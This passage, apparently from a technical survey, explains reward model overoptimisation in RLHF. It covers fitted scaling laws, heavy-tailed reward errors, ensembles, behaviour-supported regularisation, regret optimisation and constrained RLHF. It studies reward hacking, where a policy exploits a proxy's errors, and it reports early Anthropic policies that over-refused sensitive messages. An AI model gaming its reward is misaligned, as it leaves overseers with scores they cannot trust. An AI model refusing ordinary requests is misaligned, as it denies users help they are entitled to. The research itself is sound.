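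They then optimised a 1.2-billion-parameter policy against one proxy at a time, using either PPO or best-of-n sampling, and scored its responses with the gold model throughout. They shifted all scores so that the initial policy averaged zero, and scaled the gold scores to have a variance of 1.

The design captures the errors a reward model makes in imitating its annotators. It leaves out any gap between the annotators' choices and what people want, and one published example shows that this gap can matter. The prompt was the riddle "What is full of holes but still holds water?" Of 10 responses, a 12-million-parameter proxy scored "A sponge" highest, with a proxy score of 0.23 and a gold score of 0.48. The best of 100 was a sentence about tornadoes, with a proxy score of 0.90 and a gold score of −0.34. The best of 30,000 described a pothole and had a gold score of 0.55, so the gold model ranked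 a wrong answer above the right one. Averages over many prompts are much smoother than this single case, but they are still averages of a reward model's scores.

### Two fitted laws and their peaks

Gao and colleagues expressed the average gold score R as a function of d, the square root of the KL divergence between the optimised policy and the initial one:

best-of-n: R(d) = d(α − βd)

RL: R(d) = d(α − β log d)

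The constants α and β are fitted to the data and have different values for the two methods. This β is not the KL coefficient, which is always written out in full in this section. A larger α makes the gold score rise faster, and a larger β makes the gains diminish sooner.

Each curve peaks where its slope is zero. For best-of-n the slope is α − 2βd, so the peak lies at d = α/(2β), a KL divergence of α²/(4β²), and its height is α²/(4β). (A caption in the paper mistakenly gives the distance α/(2β) as the maximum score.) For RL the slope is α − β log d − β, which is zero when log d = α/β − 1. The peak therefore lies at d = e^(α/β − 1), and its height is β · e^(α/β − 1).

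Gao and colleagues show their fitted constants only in graphs, so the coefficients in this example are invented for illustration.

| Method | α | β | KL at the peak (nats) | Gold score at the peak | KL where the gain is gone (nats) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best-of-n | 0.60 | 0.15 | 4 | 0.60 | 16 |
| RL | 0.45 | 0.15 | 55 | 1.11 | 403 |
| RL, lower β | 0.45 | 0.125 | 181 | 1.68 | 1,339 |

The KL divergence of best-of-n is log n − (n − 1)/n. In the first row, the gold reward therefore peaks at about 147 samples per prompt, and it would take about 24 million samples to lose the whole gain. RL can overoptimise much more easily, because without a penalty its KL divergence grows roughly with the square of the number of training steps.

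The RL curve is also fairly flat around its peak, so a team that stops training somewhat early loses little. In the second row, stopping at 10 nats gives a gold score of 0.88, which is 79% of the maximum, and continuing past the peak to 150 nats gives 0.91.

The researchers chose the form of the best-of-n law from data with n up to 1,000, or about 6 nats, and it then predicted the results up to n = 60,000, or about 10 nats. The RL law is less certain. Its slope is infinite at d = 0, so it cannot be accurate very close to the initial policy, and the alternatives with a finite slope either extrapolated worse or needed another constant. No formula fitted the proxy scores well. They rose roughly in proportion to d, and nothing in them marked the point where the gold score began to fall.

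Independent noise in the proxy score can explain why the gold score rises more slowly than the proxy score, but not why it eventually falls. Suppose that the proxy score is the gold score plus noise, and that the gold score and the noise are independent and normally distributed. Selecting for a high proxy score then selects partly for noise, and if the two variances are equal, the gold score rises half as much as the proxy score. Gao and colleagues attribute most of the decline to responses unlike those in the proxy's training data. For example, if longer answers were always better in that data, the proxy may keep rewarding length after it has stopped helping.

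### What moves the peak

In the RL experiments, α was nearly the same for every size of proxy, while β fell smoothly as the proxy grew. The peak depends exponentially on α/β, so a small reduction in β can change it a lot. In the table, lowering β by a sixth more than triples the distance at which the peak occurs and raises its height by half.

More comparisons also gave higher gold scores and less overoptimisation, although the constants showed no clear trend. With fewer than about 2,000 comparisons, proxies of every size did little better than chance, which gives a loss of 0.693. Repeating the same data made little difference. One pass over 2,000 comparisons gave a loss of 0.686 and four passes gave 0.684, while a single pass over 8,000 gave 0.655.

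Policy size had little effect on overoptimisation, though only two sizes were compared. The 6-billion-parameter policy started with a higher gold score than the 1.2-billion-parameter policy and gained less from optimisation. However, its gold score peaked at almost the same KL divergence, and the gap between its proxy and gold scores was almost the same.

Gao and colleagues also suspected that two proxies with equal loss on held-out comparisons would be equally robust to optimisation, and found weak evidence for it. *Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models* (Raychev, Lile and Rafailov, 2026) casts doubt on this with newer models. The researchers trained judges of 0.6 to 14 billion parameters to choose the better of two stories, using labels from a 32-billion-parameter gold judge. On a fixed set of stories, judges that reasoned before giving a verdict agreed with the gold judge more often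 than judges that gave only a verdict. But when both kinds were used to label pairs of stories that a policy wrote as it trained, the verdict-only judges produced the policy with the higher peak in seven of eight matched comparisons.

When the judge and the policy each had 4 billion parameters, the policy trained with the verdict-only judge peaked at a gold-judge rating of 961 on the Elo scale used in chess, and the one trained with the reasoning judge peaked at 803. The second policy's rating then fell to 501 by step 460, so overoptimisation still occurs with recent models. The two kinds of judge were also trained differently, so reasoning itself may not explain the difference. A limited check with a different gold judge was inconclusive. Raychev and colleagues do support the earlier finding on size, since larger verdict-only judges led to better policies even when the judge was already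 larger than the policy.

### A KL penalty that acted like early stopping

In the experiments above, Gao and colleagues set the coefficient of the KL penalty to zero. They then varied it, using a policy and a proxy of 1.2 billion parameters each. A stronger penalty made the policy settle at a shorter distance from the initial model. At a given distance, the penalised policies had higher proxy scores than the unpenalised ones, but their gold scores were no better. The penalty therefore had the same effect on the gold score as stopping an unpenalised run early.

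The theory predicts the higher proxy score, because the KL-penalised objective favours the policy with the most proxy reward for its KL distance. In this experiment, the additional proxy reward brought no increase in gold reward. If the result holds generally, the KL coefficient determines where on the gold curve a run ends but cannot raise the curve's peak. Someone choosing the coefficient also needs a measure of quality other than the proxy, such as fresh human judgements, to locate the peak.

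Gao and colleagues warn that this result "could be particularly sensitive to hyperparameters", and they mostly used default PPO settings. PPO's limit on each update also slows the policy's drift from the initial model, and they could not explain why this seemed to cause less overoptimisation than an explicit penalty. The experiment is good evidence that a KL penalty can fail to improve the trade-off, but it gives little reason to think this always happens.

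RL also used far more KL divergence than best-of-n to reach and pass its peak gold score. The two methods looked much more alike when the researchers plotted gold scores against proxy scores.

How far should a policy go, then, given the data behind its reward model? Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, addressed this with a 70-billion-parameter gold model and proxies of 0.6 to 4 billion parameters, trained on up to 300,000 comparisons. In their theory, the gold scores of responses are independent draws from a normal distribution with standard deviation σ. For M comparisons and a KL limit of K nats, the gain in gold score can be at most

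σ · √( 2 · min( K, log(1 + 2pM) ) ),

where p is the share of all responses that are relevant to a given prompt. The reasoning is fairly intuitive. M comparisons involve at most 2M responses, and the best of N normal draws is only about σ√(2 log N) above the average. Likewise, a limit of K nats allows roughly as much selection as picking the best of e^K responses. Once K exceeds the logarithm of the usable data, moving further brings no more real gain and risks overoptimisation.

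The KL limit should therefore grow only with the logarithm of the data. Ten times as many comparisons justify raising it by about 2.3 nats. If p = 1, going from 30,000 to 300,000 comparisons raises the bound on the gain by about 10%. Aouad and colleagues report that a law of this form explains 97% to 99% of the variation in their experiments, which used best-of-n and direct reweighting of the reference model's responses. PPO uses KL divergence much less efficiently, so the 2.3-nat figure should not be applied to it. The law also only bounds the gain and does not predict how fast the gold score falls beyond the peak.

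### When the errors have heavy tails

*Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) proves that a KL limit can give no protection if the reward model's errors are heavy-tailed, meaning that the probability of larger errors falls more slowly than any exponential function. Some policies then earn an arbitrarily high proxy reward with almost no KL divergence from the reference model, while being no more useful than it.

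Suppose the proxy is badly wrong about a few responses and scores them above 1,000. A policy that produces such responses one time in a thousand, and otherwise behaves like the reference model, gains at least about one point of average reward. Its KL divergence from the reference model depends on how rarely the reference model produces them. If the chance of a score above t falls as 1/t³, the reference model produces them one time in a billion, and the KL divergence is only about 0.013 nats. With more extreme scores, the same one-point gain requires even less divergence. If the chance falls as e^(−t) instead, the responses are so rare that the divergence is about 1 nat, and using more extreme scores does not reduce it.

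If errors are instead light-tailed and independent of true quality, the true quality of the optimal policy rises without limit as the KL coefficient approaches zero, provided that quality has no upper bound.

To find out which case applies, Kwa and colleagues examined two open reward models, one with 1.4 billion parameters and one with 7 billion. They scored 30,000 random token sequences with each model, and 16,000 responses from a Llama chat model with the larger one. The scores looked roughly normally distributed, apart from an ambiguous result for the larger model on random text. They also searched for token sequences with unusually high scores. A policy that produced the best sequence 1% of the time would diverge from the chat model by more than 13 nats and gain less than 0.03 points of reward. The search found no sequence that, as in the proof, would give a policy high reward with little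 divergence from the chat model, although a stronger search might find one.

But light-tailed, independent errors should not cause the decline that Gao and colleagues measured. Kwa and colleagues think the errors are not independent, because the features that inflate a proxy's score may also make a response worse. They also mention that errors in OpenAI's reward models could be heavy-tailed. The first explanation fits Gao and colleagues' account of the decline better. In either case, a KL penalty alone cannot explain why preference training works as well as it does. A bounded reward, such as a program's pass-or-fail verdict, rules out the heavy-tailed failure, but a policy can still exploit errors in the reward.

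### Ensembles, and staying within the reward model's data

Disagreement between several reward models may reveal exploitable errors in any one of them. *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization* (Coste, Anwar and colleagues, 2023) trained five proxies on the same data with different random seeds and combined their scores in three ways: the mean, the lowest score, and the mean minus a fixed weight w times the variance, which penalises disagreement.

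Suppose four proxies give one response a score of 1 and the fifth gives it 6, while all five give a second response 1.5. The means are 2 and 1.5, so the mean ranks the first response higher, although a single proxy may have overrated it. The lowest scores are 1 and 1.5, and the penalised scores with w = 0.5 are 0 and 1.5, so both cautious rules rank the second response higher, on which the proxies agree.

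Coste and colleagues used a 7-billion-parameter gold model and, in their main tests, flipped 25% of the labels to imitate disagreement among annotators. With best-of-n sampling, the two cautious rules removed overoptimisation within the range tested. With PPO they only reduced it, but adding a KL penalty with a coefficient of 0.01 removed the rest with no notable loss of performance. With a single reward model, removing overoptimisation required a coefficient of 0.2, which lowered the gold score considerably. The right KL coefficient thus depends on how easily the policy can exploit the reward.

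Dai, Chen and colleagues (2025) point out in *Mitigating Reward Over-Optimization in RLHF via Behavior-Supported Regularization* that all the reward models in an ensemble may make the same mistake on unfamiliar responses. Their method, behaviour-supported policy optimisation (BSPO), tries to keep the policy to responses that resemble the reward model's training data. The reward model also learns to predict the next token in that data. A token counts as unsupported if the data's next-token distribution gives it zero probability. During RL, BSPO assigns unsupported tokens the lowest possible value, so the policy learns to avoid them. It is designed to leave the values of supported tokens unchanged.

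Dai and colleagues first checked whether the proxy makes more errors on unsupported responses. It picked the same winner as the gold model in 75.9% of comparisons with supported responses, but in only 58.1% with unsupported ones, not far above chance. In ordinary training, the number of unsupported tokens rose sharply as overoptimisation set in, while BSPO kept it low. With a 7-billion-parameter policy and three sizes of proxy, the gold score continued to rise under BSPO at KL distances where it had already begun to fall in runs with a KL penalty.

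The result suggests that a KL penalty is a crude safeguard because it depends on how far the policy's probabilities shift, regardless of whether the reward model has seen similar text. It may hold the policy back where the scores are reliable and still allow responses where they are not. BSPO separates these cases, but it cannot correct a reward model that learned the wrong preferences from familiar text, as happened with the copied summaries of 2019. Dai and colleagues also acknowledge that a gold model is more consistent than people, and that a new kind of prompt may have no supported response.

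### Changing the reward instead of limiting the policy

Wang, Liu and Blanchet (2026), in *Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Regret Optimization for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, argue that limiting how far the policy moves can contain the damage, but that the policy still optimises the same faulty proxy. *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) also accepts that a KL penalty helps keep the proxy accurate, but argues that it limits what the policy can learn. The paper instead proposes steering training towards flat regions of the objective, where small changes to the policy matter less and the proxy should stay more accurate.

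Wang and colleagues instead change the reward that the policy receives. They assume that the true rewards differ from the proxy's by a total of at most δ across all responses to a prompt. For each policy, they consider the errors within this limit that would cause the most regret, which is how far the policy falls short of the best policy under the corrected rewards. They then choose the policy whose worst-case regret is smallest.

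In the earlier example, the refusal had a reward of 0, the careful answer 1 and the harmful answer 2. With δ = 1, this method puts all probability on the harmful answer, just as plain reward maximisation would. With δ = 2, it gives 75% harmful and 25% careful answers, and with δ = 6, it gives 50% harmful answers, 33% careful answers and 17% refusals. A larger δ, which represents more doubt about the scores, spreads the probability over more responses, starting with those whose rewards are closest to the highest. The method cannot identify the top answer as harmful, because the helpfulness scores contain no information about harm.

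For training, the method becomes a bonus added to the proxy reward in GRPO. The bonus is larger for responses with a high proxy score that the policy rarely gives. In the version that worked best, δ grows with the KL divergence from the initial model, so distance serves as a measure of doubt about the reward, with no penalty attached to it. Wang and colleagues compared methods on a 0.5-billion-parameter policy, with a separate reward model as the gold standard:

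| Method | Highest gold score | Proxy score at that point | KL at that point (nats) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Regret method, δ growing with KL | 1.43 | 2.53 | 32 |
| GRPO | 1.27 | 2.80 | 39 |
| PPO | 1.20 | 2.35 | 27 |
| Ensemble, penalised for disagreement | 1.00 | 2.66 | 36 |
| BSPO | 0.96 | 2.83 | 42 |
| Ensemble mean | 0.94 | 2.55 | 33 |
| Best worst-case reward | 0.79 | 2.55 | 33 |

Here the ensembles and BSPO did worse than plain PPO, contrary to what Coste and colleagues and Dai and colleagues had found. This may be partly because the comparison uses the highest gold score during a run, which is what a team would get if it knew exactly when to stop training. Ensembles and BSPO are meant to help when a team does not know this. The policy was also very small, the researchers tuned their own method with the help of a stronger reward model, and the comparison includes no run with an explicit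 KL penalty. The ranking of these methods is therefore unsettled. Even with the best-scoring method, a team still needs to stop training in time, since Wang and colleagues observe that every method they tested can deteriorate after the policy drifts too far.

A more direct way to repair the proxy is to collect new labels on the policy's current responses and retrain it. Gao and colleagues used their RL law to estimate the benefit. Suppose that a policy covers a total distance d in k equal stages, with a new proxy for each stage, that α and β stay the same, and that the distances add up. Each stage then contributes (d/k)(α − β log(d/k)), and the total is

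R = d(α − β log d + β log k).

Retraining thus adds βd log k to the gold score. In the second row of the first table, the gold score peaks at 1.11 when d = 7.4, and splitting that distance into two stages would raise it to about 1.88. Gao and colleagues did not test this prediction, and they expect it to fail when the stages become very short.

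## A ceiling for each reward: constrained RLHF on dialogue

A team that trains against one reward model can try to stop near the peak of a curve like those Gao and colleagues measured. With several rewards, a single stopping point rarely suits them all, because optimizing one reward may still improve the text after optimizing another has begun to harm it. In *Confronting Reward Model Overoptimization with Constrained RLHF*, Moskovitz, Singh and colleagues (2023) gave each reward its own limit and used Lagrange multipliers to hold it there.

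### Two rewards and an evaluation score

They fine-tuned GPT-2 on DailyDialog, a dataset of conversations between people. The model read up to five utterances and wrote the next one. Two rewards then compared its reply with what the human speaker had said. The METEOR score measures overlap in words, synonyms and phrasing. The intent score is 1 if a classifier puts both replies in the same category, such as informing, asking or directing, and 0 otherwise.

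Moskovitz and colleagues evaluated the model's replies with automatic metrics, not human ratings. Their evaluation score, which stood in for true quality, was the average of six metrics, each rescaled to run from 0 to 1. Three compare wording with the human reply (SacreBLEU, BLEU and ROUGE-2), and three measure diversity, for example by counting different three-word sequences.

The researchers chose metrics so that too much of either reward would lower the evaluation score, and they state that they did not aim to model human preferences. The experiment can therefore test remedies for overoptimisation, but it gives no evidence of how often overoptimisation occurs or how much people would mind it.

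### Proxy points, and how correlated rewards move them

A proxy point is the value of a reward beyond which further increases lower the evaluation score. To find these points, Moskovitz and colleagues trained policies with PPO on one reward at a time, without a KL penalty and with five random seeds per reward. For both rewards, the evaluation score rose and then fell.

A proxy point found this way can be misleading, because training for one reward usually changes the other too. Suppose two rewards a and b start at 0 and quality is −(a − 1)² − (b − 1)², which is highest when both equal 1. If training for a leaves b at 0, quality peaks at a = 1. If it also raises b by half as much, quality peaks at a = 1.2, because the gain from raising b outweighs the loss from pushing a slightly past 1. If it lowers b by half as much, quality peaks at a = 0.4. Only a = 1 would be a good limit for a policy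 trained on both rewards.

Moskovitz and colleagues therefore fitted a degree-10 polynomial surface to the evaluation score as a function of both rewards, ignoring regions with little data. The surface peaked at an intent score of 0.48 and a METEOR score of 0.23, which differed from the two separate proxy points. None of the individual runs had reached this predicted peak. In a later test, these joint values worked better as thresholds than the separate ones.

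### Five objectives

They compared two methods with fixed weights and three with constraints. The μ and ξ in the methods' names are the paper's symbols for multipliers, written here as λ.

| Method | What training maximises | Constraint on each reward |
|---|---|---|
| PPO | Weighted sum of the rewards, with a KL penalty | None |
| PPO-SAT | Minus the weighted squared gaps between the rewards and their thresholds | None |
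| μ-PPO | Closeness to the reference model | At or above its threshold |
| All-PPO | Weighted sum of the rewards | At or below its threshold |
| ξ-PPO | Closeness to the reference model | Equal to its threshold |

PPO is the usual method. Its KL coefficient followed the controller that Ziegler and colleagues had introduced in 2019.

PPO-SAT is designed to bring each reward to its threshold, but it still needs fixed weights. Its squared penalty may also slightly favour replies with the wrong intent. The intent threshold is 0.48, but a single reply scores either 0 or 1. If training applies this penalty to each reply, it is 0.48² = 0.23 for a mismatch and 0.52² = 0.27 for a match.

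All-PPO applies the ceiling most literally. In the plain Lagrangian, its total reward is (w₁ − λ₁)·r₁ + (w₂ − λ₂)·r₂. Training pushes the first reward up while λ₁ is below w₁ and down once it is above. At the solution, w₁ and λ₁ cancel, so this expression doesn't hold the reward in place, and a small error in λ₁ reverses the direction of training.

### Closeness as the objective and reward as the constraint

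μ-PPO and ξ-PPO reverse the usual roles of reward and KL divergence. The policy maximises −KL(π ‖ π_ref) subject to reward thresholds, so it moves away from the reference model only as far as the thresholds require. For given multipliers, the best policy has the same form as the optimum for fixed weights, with λ₁r₁ + λ₂r₂ in the exponent, so in theory the reversal adds no new policies. The team specifies how much of each reward is enough, and training finds the corresponding weights and distance from the reference model.

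The multiplier for a minimum reward follows the rule from the first section with the sign inside the bracket flipped. An equality constraint requires removing the max(0, ·) from that rule so that the multiplier can turn negative. In the earlier example with three responses, the reference model's expected helpfulness reward is 1.10. Raising it to exactly 1.30 requires a λ of 0.42. Lowering it to exactly 1.00 requires a λ of −0.20, because the policy now has to favour responses with less reward. A constraint of at least 1.00 leaves λ at zero and the policy unchanged.

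Negative multipliers matter when rewards are correlated. With μ-PPO, a reward that has reached its threshold can keep rising even after its weight drops to zero, because training for the other reward also raises it. ξ-PPO can make the weight negative, which pushes the reward back down.

### Keeping the multipliers within bounds

Noise in the estimated rewards can make the multipliers unstable, and a threshold that the policy cannot reach would drive its multiplier up without limit. Moskovitz and colleagues therefore passed each multiplier through a sigmoid function σ, which keeps the resulting weight between 0 and 1. With N rewards, the policy's update uses the combined advantage

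A = (N − Σσ(λᵢ)) · A_KL + Σσ(λᵢ) · Aᵢ,

where A_KL is the advantage for closeness to the reference model and Aᵢ is the advantage for reward i. The weights always add up to N, so emphasis on one term comes at the expense of another. With two rewards and both multipliers at zero, closeness has weight 1 and each reward has weight 0.5. If both rewards stay below their thresholds for long, their weights approach 1 and the weight on closeness approaches 0.

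ξ-PPO replaces the sigmoid with tanh, which ranges from −1 to 1, so the weight on a reward can be negative. When both rewards are too high and each has a weight of −0.5, closeness to the reference model has a weight of 3, and the policy moves back towards that model.

Two other adjustments helped. The researchers used little momentum (0.1) in the multiplier updates, because higher momentum kept a weight high long after the policy had met the constraint. They also measured constraint violations from the rewards received instead of the value network's estimates, which were inaccurate early in training and could make an unmet constraint look satisfied.

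### Results on the dialogue task

Over five seeds, μ-PPO and ξ-PPO reached higher evaluation scores than the other three methods, with ξ-PPO slightly ahead at the end. The differences were modest, as the plotted scores range from about 0.58 to 0.70. The constraints worked roughly as intended. ξ-PPO ended near both thresholds, and All-PPO stayed below them. μ-PPO met both, but its intent score continued past the threshold, which may explain why it finished behind ξ-PPO.

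Moskovitz and colleagues used ten preliminary runs to find proxy points for the constrained methods and ten to choose PPO's weights, 1.0 for intent and 0.5 for METEOR. They attribute the constrained methods' advantage to adjusting the policy and the weights together, and add that even the optimal multipliers, if fixed from the start, need not lead to the right policy. This objection to fixed weights is strongest when several policies tie for the highest total reward. A KL term normally prevents such ties, so in theory a good fixed weighting should have matched μ-PPO and ξ-PPO. The search for thresholds probably drew on more information than the search for weights, because it used evaluation scores from many points in each run.

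PPO's weights were also tuned to one length of training. When the researchers trained PPO and ξ-PPO for three times the original 128,000 steps, with three seeds, ξ-PPO's evaluation score was more stable. This is probably the more useful result in practice, because it makes the choice of when to stop training matter less. ξ-PPO's equality constraint removes the incentive that fixed weights give to keep increasing a reward past its proxy point.

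The thresholds had to be fairly accurate. Lowering both by 10%, to 0.43 for intent and 0.21 for METEOR, made the evaluation score rise faster at first, because the policy met the easier targets sooner and could then move back towards the reference model. However, the score levelled off at a lower value. Raising both by 10%, to 0.53 and 0.25, also lowered the evaluation score. Because the weights are bounded, the term that should keep the policy close to the reference model loses its weight when the thresholds are too high, so training pushed the two rewards past the point where they were useful.

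### Searching for thresholds within one run

Ten preliminary runs of 128,000 steps each add up to 1.28 million steps before the final run begins. To avoid most of this training, Moskovitz and colleagues adjusted the thresholds during a run with the Nelder-Mead method, which needs no gradients. For two rewards, the method keeps three candidate pairs of thresholds. ξ-PPO trains the policy towards each pair, and the researchers then compute the evaluation score. The method replaces the worst pair with its reflection through the midpoint of the other two, then moves further in that direction or pulls back, depending on the new pair's score.

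Suppose the candidates for intent and METEOR are (0.40, 0.15), (0.44, 0.18) and (0.46, 0.14), and the first has the lowest evaluation score. The midpoint of the other two is (0.45, 0.16), and reflecting the first through it gives the next candidate, (0.50, 0.17).

Moskovitz and colleagues had to choose starting pairs near the initial policy's scores, because random pairs could combine a very high METEOR score with a very low intent score, which no policy could achieve. They also limited each candidate to an eighth of the total steps. The search took a single run of 256,000 steps and ended with a strong evaluation score. In one example it settled on a local peak of the fitted surface, and in another it found the highest peak. The researchers caution that the range of achievable pairs was small, so one of the starting pairs may already have been good.

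### The average policy and the last policy

All three constrained methods use gradient descent-ascent, which updates the policy and multipliers jointly, as described in the first section. Its usual guarantee is average-iterate convergence, in which the average of the policies and multipliers across all iterations approaches the solution. In last-iterate convergence, the final policy and multipliers approach the solution themselves.

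In one of the All-PPO runs, the multipliers and both rewards swung widely throughout training. *ReLOAD* (Moskovitz, O'Donoghue and colleagues, 2023) had shown that averaging over seeds can hide such swings. In its experiment, a simulated walker was trained to walk while keeping its height below a limit. Learning looked smooth when averaged over several seeds, but in single runs the walker alternated between walking normally, which broke the limit, and lying on the ground. The swings were worst for limits in the middle of the attainable range, where a proxy point is likely to lie.

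A team could in principle deploy the average by storing every intermediate policy and picking one at random for each use. In *Last-Iterate Convergence for Constrained MDPs*, Lu, Lin and colleagues (2026) object that this takes a lot of memory and that the constraint holds only on average over the random picks, so any single policy may violate it badly.

Optimistic methods damp the swings by predicting the next gradient. A simple version replaces the current gradient g_t with 2g_t − g_{t−1}. If the intent score was 0.10 below its threshold at the last step and is 0.04 below it now, the ordinary rule still raises the multiplier. The optimistic rule uses 2 · 0.04 − 0.10 = −0.02, so it starts lowering the multiplier before the score rises above the threshold.

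The method that Li and colleagues proposed for language models in 2026 makes this prediction for both the policy and the multipliers. Each iteration computes a provisional version of each, then updates the actual policy against the provisional multipliers and the actual multipliers against the provisional policy. In their small test problem, a policy chooses between two responses, earns reward for the first, and may choose it at most 30% of the time. Like All-PPO, this problem limits the same thing it rewards. The optimistic method converged to the solution, while the ordinary one kept oscillating.

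The proof assumes that some policy satisfies every constraint with slack, that rewards are bounded, and that the reference model gives every response at least a fixed minimum probability. If the policy can be any distribution and every update is exact, the final policy approaches the optimum at a geometric rate. For a network, the proof also assumes that small changes in the parameters cause only small changes in log-probabilities and that the error in each update is bounded. The gap that remains between the final policy and the optimum depends partly on the minimum probability, which is extremely small for long responses, so the guarantee may be weak in practice. The theorem also does not cover ξ-PPO as it stands, because no policy can satisfy an equality constraint with slack.

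Li and colleagues' experiment with a 7-billion-parameter model is encouraging but limited. The optimistic version ended with better reward and safety scores than the ordinary one, but the researchers deliberately chose large step sizes that make the ordinary method unstable. They describe using the extrapolated gradient only for the multiplier, with standard PPO updates for the policy. The ReLOAD paper proves that optimism in only one of the two updates is not enough for some problems, although a KL penalty may make it sufficient here.

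A simpler measure is to update the policy more often than the multipliers. Lu and colleagues prove that, for policies simpler than neural networks and given a good starting point, reaching an error of ε takes on the order of 1/ε^(2 + 3/2^K) policy updates, up to logarithmic factors, where K is the number of policy updates per multiplier update. Halving the error then takes about 11 times as many policy updates when K = 1 and about 5 times as many when K = 3.

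### The cost of knowing the true objective

Every method in the dialogue study needs some access to the true objective, whether to choose weights or to find thresholds. An automatic metric makes that access almost free. Moskovitz and colleagues suggest that a well-funded team could occasionally pause training and ask human evaluators, but precise measurements would be expensive. If the evaluation score were a human win rate, reliably distinguishing 66% from 69% would take roughly 3,800 comparisons for each policy, and finding thresholds requires evaluating many policies.

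The work also grows with the number of rewards, since a polynomial of degree 10 has 66 coefficients for two rewards and 3,003 for five. A retrained reward model would also need a new threshold, because the scale and zero point of its scores can change. This problem did not arise in the study because METEOR and intent scores have fixed scales.

The study covered one small model, one dataset and two rewards, and its published samples show that a model with a good evaluation score can still reply poorly. When a speaker said they had really wanted to get into New York University, the human reply was "I am really sorry to hear that," while the ξ-PPO model's was "What did you do?" The ξ-PPO model did better with a patient who had a sore throat. Its reply was a question about fever, while the PPO model's was a remark that the patient was always busy.

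Dai and colleagues object that ceilings, like the KL penalty, don't account for which responses the reward model can judge reliably. A ceiling also limits only the average reward, so a policy could stay under it by exploiting the reward model's errors on half of its prompts and giving low-scoring answers to the rest.

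## Helpfulness and harmlessness as two preferences: Anthropic's assistant and Llama 2-Chat

Unlike METEOR and intent scores, which a program can compute for any reply, helpfulness and harmlessness have to be learned from people, and the better of two responses may depend on which quality the annotator is judging. InstructGPT's contractors weighed both in a single ranking. In April 2022, Anthropic collected the two preferences separately and trained one reward model on both. In July 2023, Meta trained two reward models for Llama 2-Chat and wrote a rule for choosing between their scores. Both companies' assistants are long out of date, but developers still train on Anthropic's comparisons, which still contain the conflict it measured between helpfulness and harmlessness.

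### Two tasks for the crowdworkers

*Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Bai, Jones and colleagues, 2022) describes the training of assistants with 13 million to 52 billion parameters. Crowdworkers chatted with a model, usually one of the largest, which gave two responses at every turn. The worker picked one, and the conversation continued from that response.

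In the helpfulness task, workers asked for advice or help with writing and picked the more helpful and honest response. In the harmlessness task, they tried to provoke the model, for example by asking it to help plan a bank robbery, and picked the more harmful response. The reward model learned to score the less harmful one higher. The main dataset contained about 96,000 helpfulness comparisons and 44,000 harmlessness comparisons.

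Bai and colleagues mostly let the workers decide what "helpful" and "harmful" meant. On a sample of comparisons, workers and researchers agreed only about 63% of the time, compared with 77% in OpenAI's 2020 summarisation study.

Workers in the harmlessness task always picked the worse response, so those conversations deteriorated from turn to turn. This let the researchers explore how badly the models could behave, but it meant the data contained few good replies to harmful requests after the first turn.

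### Worse than chance on the other preference

To measure the conflict, Bai and colleagues trained reward models on sets of 42,000 comparisons, varying the mix from all helpfulness to all harmlessness in steps of 10%. A reward model trained on only one kind did much worse than chance on the other. If the two preferences had been unrelated, its accuracy would have been close to 50%. The model had instead learned a rule that usually gave the wrong answer on the other task, probably that complying is better than refusing if it was trained on helpfulness, or the reverse if it was trained on harmlessness.

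*Understanding Helpfulness and Harmless Tension in Reward Models* (Tanwar and Atanasova, 2026) found the same pattern in 54 small reward models trained on Anthropic's data. On easy pairs from AlpacaEval, a test of following instructions, models trained only on helpfulness chose the better response 87% of the time, compared with 18% for models trained only on harmlessness. On safety-test prompts that a model should answer, the harmlessness-only models preferred the answer to the refusal in 6% of cases.

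The conflict comes partly from the prompts. *Beyond Uniform Forgetting* (2026) notes that Anthropic's two sets of comparisons differ in their prompts as well as in the quality that workers judged. A reward model trained only on helpfulness gets few examples of requests that should be declined, and one trained only on harmlessness gets few that call for a full answer, so the two models can conflict even if the labels don't contradict each other. To separate the two judgements, *Safe RLHF* (2023) had annotators rank the same pair of responses once for each quality.

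### How the data mixture set the balance

A single reward model can do well on both helpfulness and harmlessness comparisons if it scores refusals highly only when the request is harmful. Bai and colleagues found that the larger the reward model, the less its accuracy depended on the mixture of helpfulness and harmlessness data used to train it. They suggest that larger models do better because they separate harmful from reasonable requests more reliably.

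They saw the same trend when they kept the data fixed and weighted the two losses:

total loss = helpfulness loss + w · harmlessness loss.

Raising w from 1 to 10 reduced accuracy on helpfulness by 7.4% for the reward model with 13 million parameters, but by only 1.5% for the one with 52 billion. A weight of 2 or 3 gave the best average accuracy over the two tasks, probably because it made up for the smaller number of harmlessness comparisons.

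This w multiplies a loss during reward-model training, so it works differently from the weight on a cost in the total reward. If the two datasets share no prompts and the reward model can learn any scoring function, it can minimise each loss separately, and the result is the same for every positive w. The value of w matters when the network is too small to fit both datasets, or when a prompt resembles both. For a large reward model, w therefore mainly affects borderline requests, and a developer can't use it to set precisely how much helpfulness to trade for harmlessness.

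In Tanwar and Atanasova's tests of small reward models, the mixed model correctly judged, on average, 57% of the helpfulness items and 62% of the harmlessness items that at least one single-preference model had judged correctly. This is a demanding standard, because at least one of two models with opposite tendencies will be right on most pairs. The mixed model's scores were also closer to zero, even when it chose correctly, and shrinking the scores has the same effect as raising the KL coefficient.

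Tanwar and Atanasova also identified the neurons most active on each kind of data and found that nearly half were shared. When they copied these neurons' activations from a helpfulness-only or a harmlessness-only model into the mixed one, its behaviour shifted in opposite directions. This supports the view that the two preferences compete for limited capacity, at least in models of this size.

### Over-trained harmlessness

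Early in Anthropic's project, many policies gave the same exaggerated response to any remotely sensitive message. For example, they recommended therapy or other professional help whenever a user expressed any displeasure.

Bai and colleagues traced this to a difference in difficulty. A policy can score well on a harmful request by doing little more than recognising it and replying with something like "I can't answer that", whereas being helpful takes many more skills. In one run, the policy's average harmlessness score rose to the upper end of the scores in the comparison data while its helpfulness score was still in the ordinary range. Training had therefore pushed harmlessness too far before helpfulness had improved enough.

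The researchers partly corrected this by using a larger share of helpfulness prompts during RL. The balance thus depended on both the mix of data used to train the reward model and the mix of prompts used to train the policy. Changing the prompts doesn't change how the reward model scores a response, but it trains the policy more on requests for which refusing gets a low reward.

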